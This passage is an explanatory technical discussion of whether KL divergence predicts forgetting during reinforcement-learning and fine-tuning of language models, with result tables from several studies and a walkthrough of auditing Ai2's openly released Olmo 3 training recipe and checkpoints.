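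Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but they found KL a less reliable predictor of it. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. They compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and with "self-SFT", which uses correct answers from the model's initial version instead. For the two smallest models, they also measured forward KL on 100 examples from the trained task. Each cell gives this KL, followed by the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points.

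| Model and trained task | GRPO | Self-SFT | Fine-tuning on the larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 2.6 / 1.6 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.1 / 0.3 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 70.6 / −0.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 1.5 / 0.6 | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 0.4 / 0.5 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 |
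| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 34.9 / 0.9 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

In every row, GRPO has the smallest KL and forgets the least, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. One Llama model had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on average, while a Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, or 0.54 using ranks, which removes the influence of the very large Countdown figures.

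Both results can hold. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted their curves to many runs from the same starting model, whereas the correlation of 0.52 combines two models and three tasks. A team could reasonably use KL to compare its own runs on one task, after measuring forgetting directly in a few of them. But it has no basis for applying a fixed limit, such as 10 nats, to another model or task.

The self-SFT column also shows that fine-tuning on a model's own selected responses can cause heavy forgetting. The Countdown figures may be large partly because they measure forward KL, which grows without limit as a policy stops producing the wrong answers its starting model gave. But the losses on other tasks were real. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning reached comparable accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting.

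GRPO had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0) in every setting except Llama models trained on IFEval. Lambert classes both studies as "implicit regularization", meaning restraint that comes from the training method without an explicit penalty. When forgetting is the concern, the source of the training samples is therefore worth checking before β.

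Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, so old abilities need to be tested directly. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, it caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from what the model already did. In the database-query experiment of Li, Zhou and colleagues, GRPO without a penalty lowered mathematics scores. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a shift on the new task damages old skills, and whether their result holds for the largest models or for training on samples from outdated policies.

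### Reading an open recipe: Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* is good to practice on because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the weights after each stage of training, along with the data, code and training logs. The family includes Think models, which write out long reasoning, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement-learning stage has no KL penalty (β = 0) and therefore no reference model. The DPO stage compares the policy with a reference model, but its coefficient has no effect on later training. The natural baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning changed is the DPO checkpoint it started from. The remaining restraints, clipping and a cap on the weights that correct for differences between the generation and training software, limit only individual updates.

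For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%, meaning six or more correct. Because eight samples give only a rough estimate, the rule keeps about 32% of prompts that the model really solves 75% of the time and removes 14% of those it solves half the time. During training, the code also discards groups of responses whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts to replace them. The 32-billion-parameter Think model reused the smaller model's filtered prompts. A KL measured on these prompts reflects behaviour on problems that the 7B starting model often failed, so an auditor should add easy and unrelated prompts.

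**Reference outputs.** Mathematics answers must match a gold answer, code must pass tests, and responses to constrained requests must meet every constraint. For chat, Qwen3 32B scores each response from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one exists. The DPO pairs use Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. The contrast between them mattered in a test on a development model, where fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Because Qwen3 32B both wrote the chosen responses and later judged the chat answers, a held-out judge should come from another model family.

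The published scores already show uneven effects. PopQA is a test of factual recall.

| | Think 7B, fine-tuned | Think 7B, DPO | Think 7B, final | Instruct 32B, fine-tuned | Instruct 32B, DPO | Instruct 32B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
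| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the Instruct model's mathematics score but lowered its chat score by ten points. In the same stage, the PopQA score of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which is not in the table, fell from 20.7 to 14.1. These declines may come from forgetting, a change in style that the AlpacaEval judge scores lower, or both. The gains on IFBench also need checking, because Yoon and colleagues found that training on constraints like those in IFBench can make answers worse in other ways.

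An outsider can estimate how far a final model has moved from its DPO checkpoint by sampling responses from the final model at temperature 1, scoring each one under both checkpoints with the same software, and averaging the log-ratios. Doing this separately for mathematics, chat and factual questions would show whether the model also moved on prompts unlike those it trained on. Sampling from the DPO checkpoint instead gives the forward KL that Shenfeld and colleagues used. The Think models would generate about 29 million tokens for 500 prompts with four responses each, assuming the average response length reported for training.

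Ai2 first released the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model after 750 steps and then, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement, continued the same run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, had trained for 2,300 steps and scored 68.1 on IFBench, up from 47.6. Anyone can compare both releases with their common DPO checkpoint to see how far the policy moved in the additional steps without a KL penalty. If a held-out judge rates the later model's answers no better, much of the IFBench gain may be specific to the constraints.

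Ai2 published no matching run with a KL penalty, so readers can't tell from the checkpoints what the penalty would have changed. But the DPO checkpoint, prompts and code are available, and Ai2 repeated its 7-billion-parameter Think run in six days on its newer software, so another group with enough hardware could train the missing run.
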